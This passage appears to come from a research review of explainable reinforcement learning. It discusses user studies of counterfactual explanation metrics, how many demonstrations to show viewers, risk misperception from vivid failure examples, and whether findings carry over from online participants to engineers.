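The other study, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), concerns the automatic scores that researchers often use in place of participants. It compared seven common metrics, including the number of features changed and the size of the changes, with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Only one metric, which measures how clearly the altered case belongs to its new class, correlated significantly with ratings of overall quality. Its correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 9% of the variation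 in those ratings.

People's preferences also depended on the topic. For mushrooms, they preferred fewer and smaller changes, and for obesity, they tended to prefer explanations that covered more. Combinations of the metrics did not reliably predict the ratings. With only 25 to 30 explanations per topic, the study could have missed weaker relationships, but it should have detected a metric that closely matched people's judgements.

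ACTER's search also favours few, small changes, and the study gives reason to doubt that people always like the resulting explanations. Even a metric that matched the ratings would need checking against a task with correct answers, because the ratings are weak evidence of understanding.

### How much to show, and how bad

In pilot tests, Amitai and colleagues found that showing more pairs of trajectories made their study longer and more mentally demanding, and they settled on four per agent. Frost and colleagues showed ten videos. REACT usually selects ten demonstrations too, but Altmann and colleagues did not test them on people. None of these studies measured how the number of demonstrations affects understanding, so the best number is unknown.

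People's stated preferences also don't settle whether explanations help them. Participants in van der Waa and colleagues' study wanted plenty of information about a small grid, while most participants in Amitai and colleagues' study ranked the most informative explanation last, yet did best with it.

Watching random demonstrations soon takes longer than most people would spend. If an agent fails from 5% of its starting states, a viewer must watch 59 randomly chosen runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 20 minutes, longer than the 14 minutes the typical participant took to complete the whole Ms. Pac-Man survey. A program can save time by selecting the failures, but then the viewer may overestimate how common they are.

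People tend to judge an event as more likely when an example comes easily to mind (the availability heuristic), so a vivid worst case could distort their judgement of risk. On the wider icy ledge described earlier, for example, one of the three scenarios shows a fall that happens once in 125 runs. None of these studies measured whether viewers overestimate the danger after seeing such a case. The people in Frost and colleagues' study who saw only ordinary runs underestimated it, which suggests that viewers generalise from what they are shown. Researchers could test for overestimation by asking people how many of 1,000 runs would fail, with and without the true frequency printed beside the worst case.

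### From online participants to engineers

Most participants in these studies were members of the public who spent a short time on a small game. Frost and colleagues noticed that many assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people who saw only the next action gave survival as the goal in 144 of 400 answers, although it was the goal in only 100 of the 400. Towers and colleagues suspect that participants tended to assume the agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than lose a life. Engineers who have watched agents fail in training are less likely to make either assumption, so an explanation that corrects them may help the public more than it helps engineers. But engineers have the time and knowledge to notice details that other viewers miss, so they may get more from an explanation.

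There is little direct evidence on whether the explanations help experts. The participants in the SSX study had technical backgrounds but weren't necessarily AI experts, and the study did not compare them with anyone else. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) showed experts causal graphs of an agent's play in MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. The experts found the graphs useful for inspecting high-level strategy, but the study was exploratory and qualitative, and their judgment of usefulness is again an opinion.

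The tasks also differ from an engineer's work. An engineer deciding whether to deploy a policy must judge how often it will fail, how serious the failures will be and whether anyone can prevent them. The closest task in these studies is Frost and colleagues' test of whether people could predict success, in which no method had a significant advantage. Participants also received a fixed set of clips, whereas an engineer with a question about a clip can rerun the policy with a different action or starting state.

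A more relevant study would ask engineers which of several policies with known faults are safe to deploy. Half the engineers would use an explanation method, and the other half would spend the same time watching ordinary test runs. Without the second group, any improvement might be due only to extra time spent watching the agent.
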